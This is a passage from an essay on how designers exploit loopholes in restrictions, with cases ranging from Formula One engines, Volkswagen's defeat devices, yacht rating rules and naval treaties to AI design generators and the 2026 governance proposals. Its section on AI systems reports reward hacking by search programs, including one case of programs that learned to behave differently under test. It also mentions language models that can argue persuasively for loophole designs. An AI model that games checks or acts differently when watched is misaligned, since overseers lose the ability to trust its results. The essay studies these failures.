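The rules limit how fast fuel energy can enter the engine, so power rises in proportion to efficiency. In an engine of about 540 horsepower, raising the compression ratio from 16:1 to 18:1 would add 2.3%, or about 12 horsepower. Wolff's figure corresponds to a ratio of about 16.3 to 16.5 when the engine is hot, so the two sides may have assumed different ratios. In Autosport's view, Mercedes was well short of 18:1, which supports the smaller figure, but real engines don't follow the formula exactly and neither side was neutral.

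Audi, Ferrari and Honda complained to the FIA, citing a general article that requires cars to comply "in their entirety at all times during a competition". Mercedes could point to the specific article on ambient temperature. Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's director for single-seater racing, told Autosport that the aim had always been to keep the ratio at 16:1, but the wording left ways to exceed it.

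The FIA couldn't correct the wording alone, because a change also needed the support of four of the five engine manufacturers and the company that runs the championship. The FIA and the manufacturers first had to work out how to measure the change in an engine between cold and hot. The original proposal would have added a test at 130°C from 1 August. The final version, which all five manufacturers accepted in February, brought this forward to 1 June and kept the cold test until the end of the year. From 2027 the FIA will test engines only when they are hot.

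Wolff said that rivals had wanted only a hot test so that they could exceed a compression ratio of 16:1 when cold. Noble explains that a conventional engine that meets the limit cold falls below it when hot, so a single hot test in 2027 will let the other manufacturers recover that loss. Although cars race with hot engines, an engine that passes the hot test could still behave differently in a race, because parts of a piston get much hotter than 130°C. The FIA therefore also banned any component that "is designed or functions" to raise the ratio above 16 in operation (Cleeren, 2026, *FIA announces clampdown on compression ratio tests from June 2026*).

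Kimi Antonelli won the 2026 championship for Mercedes. TheJudge13's *Mercedes cheating claims resurface after Antonelli's championship triumph* (2026) reports that there has been no finding that the team broke the rules. The new test may have been weaker than it sounded, however. F1VILÁG's *Véget érhet a Mercedes kettős égésterének története* (2026), which relies on unconfirmed Italian reports, says that inspectors found nothing abnormal, but that they had to let the heated cylinder head cool before measuring it. It adds that a tolerance allowed ratios up to 16.7:1. If these reports are right, inspectors spent the rest of 2026 enforcing a limit for hot engines by measuring partly cooled ones. The article also says that from 2027, a sensor inside the cylinder will measure the ratio while the engine is running.

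Formula One had faced this problem before. *FIA responds to teams over Ferrari settlement objection* quotes the FIA's suspicion that Ferrari's 2019 engine was not within the limits "at all times". The FIA settled with Ferrari and kept the details private, which angered the seven teams that didn't use Ferrari engines.

### When passing the test is fraud

Volkswagen's diesel cars also passed a test and behaved differently outside it. Regulators limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit and measured it in a laboratory, with the car on rollers. Volkswagen put software in about 11 million cars to detect the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit.

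Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by testing cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. They published their measurements in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating to American regulators in 2015.

American law already banned devices that weaken emission controls in normal driving, and manufacturers had to disclose how their controls worked. Volkswagen hid the software, lied about the results, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. Mercedes relied on a measuring condition written into the rule, and Cleeren reports that the team had been assured that its engine was legal. The two companies behaved very differently, but a reviewer who looked only at test results would have missed what both had done.

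European regulators adopted a similar remedy, though, adding emissions tests on real roads from 2017. A test that varies from one car to the next is harder to recognise, but its results are harder to compare, so regulators had to allow a wider margin above the laboratory limit.

### Yachts shaped by a rating formula

The International Offshore Rule, which governed many yacht races from about 1970, banned few designs outright. It calculated a rating from measurements of a yacht's hull, sails and stability, and the rating set the yacht's time allowance. A designer could win by making a yacht faster or by making it rate as slower than it was. Treaty limits on tonnage similarly gave navies a reason to understate the size of their ships.

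Measurers took hull dimensions at fixed points, so designers added bumps to the hulls at those points. The formula also gave a less favourable rating to yachts that resisted leaning over, on the assumption that they were faster. Designers could improve the rating by placing ballast higher, and recover some of the lost stability with a wide hull and a crew sitting along the edge. But a wide, shallow hull with high ballast can be fairly stable upside down.

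In August 1979 a storm hit the Fastnet Race, which runs from the south coast of England to a rock off Ireland and back. Only 85 of the 303 yachts finished. Crews abandoned 24 yachts, and 15 competitors died. About a third of the yachts whose crews answered the official inquiry's questionnaire had rolled beyond horizontal.

The inquiry, by the Royal Yachting Association and the Royal Ocean Racing Club, attributed the severe knockdowns mainly to the size and shape of the breaking waves, and did not conclude that the rating rule had caused the disaster. But it raised concerns about the stability of some modern yachts. It compared a Contessa 32, a fairly traditional design, with a light racing yacht of similar length. The Contessa would right itself from angles up to about 155 degrees, and the racing yacht only up to about 117. The race doesn't show how much this difference mattered, because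 the smallest yachts fared worst and a big wave can roll a small yacht of almost any shape.

A later American study of capsizing was firmer about the danger of wide, light yachts, and produced a simple screening formula. With beam B in feet and weight D in pounds, a yacht passes if

B / (D/64)^(1/3) ≤ 2

A yacht 10.5 feet wide that weighs 8,000 pounds scores 2.1 on the formula and fails. Another 1,300 pounds of lead would let it pass, even if the owner bolted the lead to the cabin roof, where it would make a capsize more likely. The formula works as a rough guide to yachts that people designed with other goals in mind, but it would be a bad target for a generator.

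The rating rule made stability, a safety feature, count against the designer. A complexity limit based on the number of parts does the same if it counts a relief valve, a guard or a second sensor as a part, because a generator could meet the limit by leaving it out.

### What regulators do about loopholes

The mildest response is a clarification, in which the regulator says how it will read an existing rule. This excludes few good designs if it comes before anyone has spent much money. Laurent Mekies, who runs Red Bull's team, told Autosport during the engine dispute, "Tell us what we're allowed to do, and the rest matters little". But the FIA didn't know what the manufacturers' solutions were, according to Tombazis, quoted by RacingNews365. Teams hide their best ideas, so a regulator often has to clarify a rule without having seen the design.

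A mid-season ban works faster, but it destroys the value of work that was legal when the team did it. Frequent bans of this kind will make teams put less effort into unusual ideas, including good ones. Leaving a loophole open until a later season lets the inventor keep the reward, and everyone else has to spend money to copy the design. The engine manufacturers got a compromise of three months' notice and permission to modify their engines within their spending limit.

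Requiring a standard part removes the opportunity to exploit the rules for designing it. Since 2008, every Formula One car has used the same model of electronic control unit, which makes it much harder for teams to hide banned driver aids in their own electronics. But no team can win by designing a better unit, and any fault in it affects every car. A generator that has to build from an approved library of parts faces the same trade-off.

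Formula One has also capped most team spending since 2021, initially at $145 million a year. It separately limits wind-tunnel time and airflow simulations, with the tightest limits for the most successful teams. These rules restrict how much teams can search for better designs, rather than the designs themselves. A company could similarly limit how many candidates a generator may try. The generator would then be less likely to find obscure loopholes, but also less likely to find obscure improvements. The limit wouldn't help with a loophole that the generator finds in its first few attempts.

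A rule can also state its purpose, so that it covers devices nobody has thought of yet and should need fewer amendments. But the rule that Murray got around already referred to a part's primary function. It failed because the officials accepted a share of airflow as the test of purpose. The new engine rule is better because it covers parts that raise the ratio for any reason, as well as parts designed to raise it. The drawback of such rules is that an engineer, who could check a limit of 175 mm with a ruler, has to guess how an official will judge a purpose and may drop a good idea to be safe.

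A developer that sets its own restriction on a design generator can fix loopholes faster than the FIA can. An engineer can close one and rerun the search the same afternoon, without getting four competitors to agree. An industry standard would lose most of this advantage, because companies that may be profiting from the old wording would have to agree to change it.

### AI systems and the letter of an objective

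A search program can exploit a rule without understanding it. If a loophole in the rules permits a design that scores well, a thorough enough search will tend to find it. Researchers who evolve programs and machines have many examples of this.

Westley Weimer and colleagues used an evolutionary system to repair faulty software. The tests for one sorting program checked only whether its output was in order. The system changed the program to return an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order. Like the double diffuser, this change exploited a gap in a definition. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input would close the gap.

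In the 1990s Robert Feldt evolved controllers for a system that stops landing aircraft, and scored them higher for putting less force on the plane. Some controllers applied a force so large that its value overflowed in the simulator and registered as zero. They got perfect scores, although the force would have killed the pilot. Restricting the designs to familiar controller layouts might not have prevented this, because an ordinary controller with extreme settings could produce the same force.

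Charles Ofria's experiment is closer to the Volkswagen case. Ofria studied small computer programs that copied themselves and mutated, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed the fast ones. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received that environment's inputs, and to copy quickly again outside it. Nobody programmed this deception. It evolved because the test removed every fast program that behaved consistently, and the only fast programs left were those that behaved differently under test.

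Newer systems can also exploit rules. GPT-6 Astra proposed longer stents, and Ma and colleagues had to guard against weakened specifications. Unlike a blind search, a language model can usually work out what a rule is for, but this helps only if training or instructions give it a reason to respect that purpose. Understanding the rule could also make loopholes harder to catch, because the model can argue persuasively for a part, as Murray did for the fan.

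### Complexity that moves out of the count

Suppose a regulator wants generators to produce modular machines, like the earlier one with 12 parts in three modules, which needed 21 checks instead of 66. The table shows how a generator could make the fully connected machine meet a series of increasingly strict rules.

| Rule | Design that complies | Where the complexity is |
|---|---|---|
| At most four parts in a module | The same machine, with boundaries drawn around groups of four parts | 48 links between modules |
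| Also, one connector between each pair of modules | 16 links bundled into each connector | Inside the connectors |
| Also, one wire in each connector | The 16 signals sent in turn along the wire | In the timing and coding of the signals |
| At most three parts in the whole machine | Each module merged into one intricate part | In the shapes of the parts |

In the first row, the generator has changed only the labels. A reviewer who checked the size of each module and assumed one simple interface per pair would count 21 checks and miss 45. Limiting connectors changes how the connections are packaged, but each part still affects all the others. The third row can be worse than the original, because a reviewer now has to learn a code to see what information the parts exchange. For example, a generator could pack two settings, 250 and 731, into the single value 250,731.

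The methods in the third and fourth rows work best for different machines. Electronic signals are easy to combine on a wire, but forces and heat aren't, so a generator of mechanical designs would be more likely to merge parts, which 3D printing makes easy. An engineer may merge parts for good reasons, such as removing joints that could leak, so a ban on merging would exclude some safer designs too.

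A regulator could penalize the description length of the whole machine, including the connectors, the signal codes and the shapes of the parts. Competitors would then gain less by moving complexity from one place to another, but the problems of description length would return.

Another approach is to test whether the modules are really independent. One team could write down everything a module receives and sends through its interface, and a second team, or a separate generator, could build a replacement from that description alone. If the machine fails with the replacement, the modules probably depend on something the description left out, such as heat or an undocumented signal. This test would be much harder to pass by relabelling parts, but it would take far more work than counting them. A replacement that passed could also still fail in untested conditions.

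## Whether restrictions survive competition between firms and states

Even a rule without loopholes works only while firms keep to it. A firm that does so gives up some performance. In return it saves on review, because its designs are easier to check, and on liability, because fewer of them should hurt anyone. It also avoids any fine for breaking the rule. Let V be the value of the lost performance, S the savings, F the fine and p the chance that a regulator catches a firm that breaks the rule. The firm has a financial reason to keep to the restriction if

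S + pF > V

Suppose a restriction lowers the performance of a firm's product by 5%, a loss worth $50 million, but also saves the firm $20 million. Complying then leaves the firm $30 million worse off, so if the fine for violations is $100 million, the firm will comply only if the chance of detection is above 30%. If the chance were 5%, the fine would have to exceed $600 million, which a small firm couldn't pay.

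Chip makers add scan chains without the threat of a fine because the savings outweigh the lost area and speed. Bicycle makers had no such incentive to keep using interchangeable parts once Shimano's shifters worked better.

The value of the lost performance also depends on what rivals do. Suppose $40 million of the $50 million is business the firm would take from its one rival, and the other $10 million is extra money customers would pay for better products. The table shows how much the firm gains or loses if there is no fine, compared with both firms keeping to the restriction.

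| | Rival keeps to it | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps to it | 0 | –$40 million |
| Firm drops it | +$30 million | –$10 million |

The firm is $30 million better off if it drops the restriction, whatever the rival does. But if both firms drop it, each is $10 million worse off than if both had kept it. Firms in this position have a good reason to ask for a law that binds them all, even if none would keep to the restriction alone.

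### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

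If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the result takes only a few lines. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

s = μ/(en)

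or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table applies the formulas for three levels of information, with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding more teams usually does. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know one another's capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety.

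For design restrictions, the most useful quantity is μ, the range of skill among teams divided by the advantage a team gets by dropping all its precautions. If a restriction lowers performance by 5 points and the firms' generators differ by up to 50 points, μ is 10. With two bitter rivals, the risk of disaster then falls to zero if neither knows any team's capability, including its own, about 1% if each knows only its own, and about 10% if both capabilities are public. The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which is far too pessimistic for most products, so the percentages are more useful here as a measure of how much precaution competition removes. By that measure, restrictions that reduce performance slightly should survive much better than those that reduce it a lot.

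The model also has one race, one winner and no regulator, and the winning team bears all the harm from any disaster. A firm that sells a dangerous machine usually bears only part of the harm, so it would cut safety further than the model predicts. On the other hand, several firms can make money in most markets, so having a slightly worse product rarely puts a firm out of business.

Newer models differ on whether fear of a disaster would restrain competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players keep racing however large the catastrophe would be, because they lose so much by coming second. This difference matters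 less for ordinary designs. One unreadable radio chip carries little risk, and both models allow the race to continue when risk is low.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. The results probably differ because teams in the older model choose only once, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint. Firms that interact repeatedly can respond, but only if they can see that a rival is holding back.

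*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from human participants. They responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment was a game, and a company's board has more to lose than the participants did. But the result suggests that a restriction is most likely to fail first at the firm in second place.

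### When safer tools lead to riskier designs

Robert Trager and colleagues modelled the trade-off between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer and tell everyone, yet a few years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. The cause is risk compensation, in which each company uses the safety improvement to get more performance at the same level of risk because its rivals will do the same.

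The same could happen with tools for reviewing designs. Suppose a new tool lets reviewers follow a machine with 200 parts as reliably as they used to follow one with 100. A firm could stay at 100 parts and have a safer product, or move to 200 and have a better one at the old level of risk.

Risk compensation stops at the model's performance boundary, where extra performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies already at the boundary have little use for a safety improvement except to be safer. Trusses are close to it, since fairly simple ones already use little more material than the theoretical minimum. A tool for checking more complicated trusses would therefore give engineers little reason to build them. Radio chips are probably much further from the boundary, because designers keep finding large gains in unfamiliar shapes. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety improvement could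 raise total risk in the model, but that this is highly unlikely in practice.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, extends the idea to two states whose technical knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, or use a safer or a more capable version now. A disaster harms both states, and in the model greater hostility between them never reduces that risk. If they are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state is far behind, the weaker state doesn't gamble with safety unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the weaker state is fairly close, it gambles with safety to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

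In this model, making a technology safer can increase total risk until its safety passes a threshold, after which further improvements always reduce it. Rivals with little enmity need a larger improvement to reach that threshold, because they start out more cautious and so have more caution to lose. A government that helped its industry review complicated designs would therefore do well to also limit their complexity.

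### Selection, oversight and cheaper restrictions

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and militaries will select AI systems much as nature selects animals. Such selection requires only variation, a way for successful variants to pass on their traits, and differences in how fast they spread. Design generators meet all three conditions because firms use different restrictions, copy whatever sells, and lose customers if their products are worse. A safeguard that reduces performance should therefore gradually disappear.

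Unrestricted designs gain market share faster when the restriction sacrifices more performance. Suppose they start with 10% of a market, and sales shift in proportion to performance with each product generation. If restricted designs perform 5% worse, unrestricted designs take about 43 generations to reach half the market. That is 86 years if a generation lasts two years, but ten months if a generator produces a new generation every week. If restricted designs perform 76% worse, as estimated for neutron-star detectors, unrestricted designs reach half the market within two generations.

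This argument is strong for markets with no rules, but selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and a regulator can change those rewards. A design that nobody may sell has no customers, however well it performs. Hendrycks accepts this, and recommends both institutions that encourage cooperation and constraints on what AI systems may do.

Drexler is more optimistic about human control. Speed matters in missile defence and financial trading, so competition pushes people to let machines decide. Speed matters much less in strategy, where an AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose. Senior decision-makers would lose little by keeping their authority, so Drexler expects them to keep it. Drexler also says that oversight adds value in design work because it is how clients get what they want.

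Most design is slow enough for this argument to apply. If a factory needs weeks to prepare for a new part, an engineer can spend a day choosing one. But the argument supports having a person approve designs, and has little bearing on whether to restrict the designs that person may approve. A client can choose between three radio chips by price, range and predicted risk without understanding how any of them works. The choice takes a day, while a restriction reduces the performance of every chip sold. Design can also become urgent in wartime, when drone makers may revise their products every few weeks.

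Drexler also warns that systems which give people what they think they want can still cause enormous problems, and that competition for market share can favour appealing but harmful products. Oversight that benefits the client doesn't necessarily protect anyone else.

Flint would remove the cost instead. *Search versus design* predicts that enormous economic prizes will create a great temptation to deploy products that nobody has reason to trust. If automated design, in Flint's sense, could match search, V would be zero and even small savings would be enough to keep firms within the restriction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends, for AI systems themselves, measuring the trade-off on realistic tasks and improving the safe design to reduce it. For example, having a model write out its reasoning improves its answers and makes it easier to oversee.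 That benefit lasts only as long as models need to write out their reasoning to do well.

This seems the best of the three approaches where it is possible, because it needs no inspectors. Toshiba's experience is encouraging: its processor core built from standard cells beat a custom version. But unrestricted search will also improve as computing gets cheaper, so developers would have to keep closing the gap between restricted and unrestricted designs. They may never close it where integral designs have a physical advantage, as in jet engines.

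### Warships built to a treaty

States have tried restricting each other's designs. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers. It also limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The treaty was meant to limit naval strength and spending rather than to make designs easier to review, but the incentives to comply or cheat were similar.

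The limits saved the five countries a great deal of money. Japan had been spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy, and none of the five wanted to pay for another battleship race. For more than a decade they mostly kept to the limits on numbers, and they scrapped many ships to do so.

Designers then worked to fit the limits. The British battleships Nelson and Rodney carried all nine of their main guns ahead of the bridge, which shortened the stretch of hull that needed the thickest armour. Both ships were more than 1,000 tons under the limit. Most earlier cruisers had been much smaller than the treaty limit, but the navies now built up to it, with ships of about 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, because anything less would be weaker than a rival's.

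The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 didn't count carriers under 10,000 tons, so Japan designed one, the Ryūjō, to fit under that limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 ended this exemption and capped total cruiser tonnage, with separate allowances for cruisers with guns above and below 6.1 inches. Japan responded with the Mogami class, which carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns that the navy later replaced with 8-inch guns.

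The London treaty also exempted ships of up to 600 tons. Japan built torpedo boats below that size and loaded them with the weapons of a larger ship to get as much as possible out of the exemption. This made one of them, the Tomozuru, top-heavy, and it capsized in a storm in 1934. About 100 of its crew died.

Some navies secretly exceeded the limits. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were more than 1,000 tons over. The excess was hard to see because a thousand extra tons lowers a cruiser that size only about 40 centimetres in the water, and a full load of fuel, which the treaty didn't count, lowered it more than that. The treaties had no inspectors and relied on the figures each government declared. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia went into dock at Gibraltar after an explosion, and British officers could see that it was overweight, but the treaty set no penalty. Germany, which had accepted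 the same battleship limit in a separate agreement with Britain, declared the Bismarck at 35,000 tons when it displaced more than 41,000.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. It then began the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 that limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16-inch guns if Japan refused to join. When Japan refused, the United States switched its next battleships to 16-inch guns. Britain had needed to order its guns early, so its new battleships went to war with 14-inch guns.

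The agreement imposed no fine for leaving, so the only penalty was that rivals would start building too. It held as long as every government thought a race would be worse for it than the limits. Once Japan's leaders decided otherwise, nothing else kept them in the agreement.

### Tankers that had to enter American ports

Oil tankers are a more encouraging case. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, the United States required new tankers using its ports to have double hulls and phased out single-hulled ones by 2015. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted a similar rule in 1992. A second hull adds roughly 10 to 20% to the cost of building a tanker, which is more than the 5% in the opening example. Yet the requirements have lasted over thirty years, and single-hulled tankers have almost disappeared from the international oil trade.

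An owner who ignored the double-hull rule would lose access to the world's largest oil importer at the time, and that access was worth far more than a second hull cost. Detection was nearly certain, because a tanker has to come into port to deliver its oil and an inspector can climb into the space between the hulls. Rivals on the same routes had to pay for a second hull too, so nobody lost much business by complying.

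The rule also excluded at least one promising alternative. In a mid-deck tanker, a horizontal deck divides the cargo so that if the bottom tears, water pressure keeps most of the oil in. The International Maritime Organization accepted this design as equivalent to a double hull, but the United States didn't, and shipowners had little reason to order a tanker that couldn't go there. A requirement for a familiar design in one large market can therefore determine what the whole world builds, even when the requirement is mistaken.

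### What an inspector can check

A regulator can buy a product and take it apart to check whether it follows a rule about parts, connections or materials, without the maker's knowledge or cooperation. The inspection doesn't show how the generator found the design, but often that doesn't matter, because a restriction on the design space applies to the finished design.

Many designs never go on sale. A company that designs a chip for its own data centres, or a program that runs only on its own servers, has no reason to let outsiders see it. Programs are harder to police than chips because the company can change them the day after an inspection. Only employees could report a breach, and they may not know which designs broke the rule.

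Chip factories could enforce the restrictions. They already run automatic checks on every layout to make sure they can manufacture it, and could use the same step to confirm that scan chains are present or to flag unapproved cells. Many companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences in a similar way. A check at the factory would cover chips for private use as well as chips for sale, and only a few factories make leading-edge chips. But the check would find only violations that a program can recognise, and a state with its own factory could switch it off.

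Weapons are the hardest case. American and Russian inspectors used to count the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' shape. That works for a limit on numbers, because the inspector doesn't need to see the design. A rule that weapons must be inspectable, or use only known principles, would require the inspector to see the design, which is what the owner most wants to hide.

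A zero-knowledge proof can show that a file obeys a rule without revealing the file, so a state could in principle prove that a secret circuit design uses only permitted parts. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the circuit in the weapon matches the file. The rule would also have to be exact enough for a program to check, so this method could not enforce a requirement that a person be able to understand the design.

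### Policy in late 2026

No law, treaty or technical standard in force seems to require that designs from AI systems be modular, conventional or explainable. Existing product rules apply equally to human and AI designs, so an AI-designed pressure vessel has to meet the same code as any other. These rules generally don't require an explanation of how a product works. American regulators, for example, can approve a safe and effective drug even if nobody knows how it works. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but that requirement doesn't apply yet, and it covers the AI system rather than the bracket or chip it designs.

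The main proposals of 2026 are about AI developers. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI systems, and pacing of the most advanced models.

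The speed limit comes closest to a restriction on what AI may design, since it covers AI systems that help build their successors. It would delay that work without requiring the successor to be any easier to understand. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that the law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. We would expect a shorter voluntary wait from the table of two firms, since a company that acts alone risks losing business to rivals that don't wait.

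Evaluators inside companies could matter more for design restrictions. An evaluator with an employee's access could see chips and programs that are never sold, which would raise the chance of detecting violations where it is lowest. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

Amodei also argues that good practice can spread without a law, in what Anthropic calls a "Race to the Top". He says new recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, which makes those companies more interested in the same practices. If so, a restriction helps a firm recruit as well as bringing savings. But Amodei heads the company that benefits and gives no figures, and recruits are more likely to notice a published safety policy than a rule about circuit layouts.

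Critics doubt that the industry can restrain itself. Amodei compares outside monitoring of Anthropic with the supervision of banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. This objection is good because, if the penalty F is zero, a higher chance of detection does nothing except perhaps embarrass the company. The November principles partly answer it by asking for legislation, though a law would still need penalties large enough to deter companies.

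The arrangements are voluntary for now. In late September, President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord on safety controls, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is not legally binding, according to Kanchwala (2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) describes American legislation as largely stalled but says this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

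Talks between the United States and China are at an early stage. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Within a week, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that Trump was much cooler on cooperation. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Neither government has publicly proposed limits on what AI systems may design. Weapons would be the obvious subject of such limits. The two governments would then face the same problem as the navies of the 1930s, but with designs that are much easier to hide than a cruiser.
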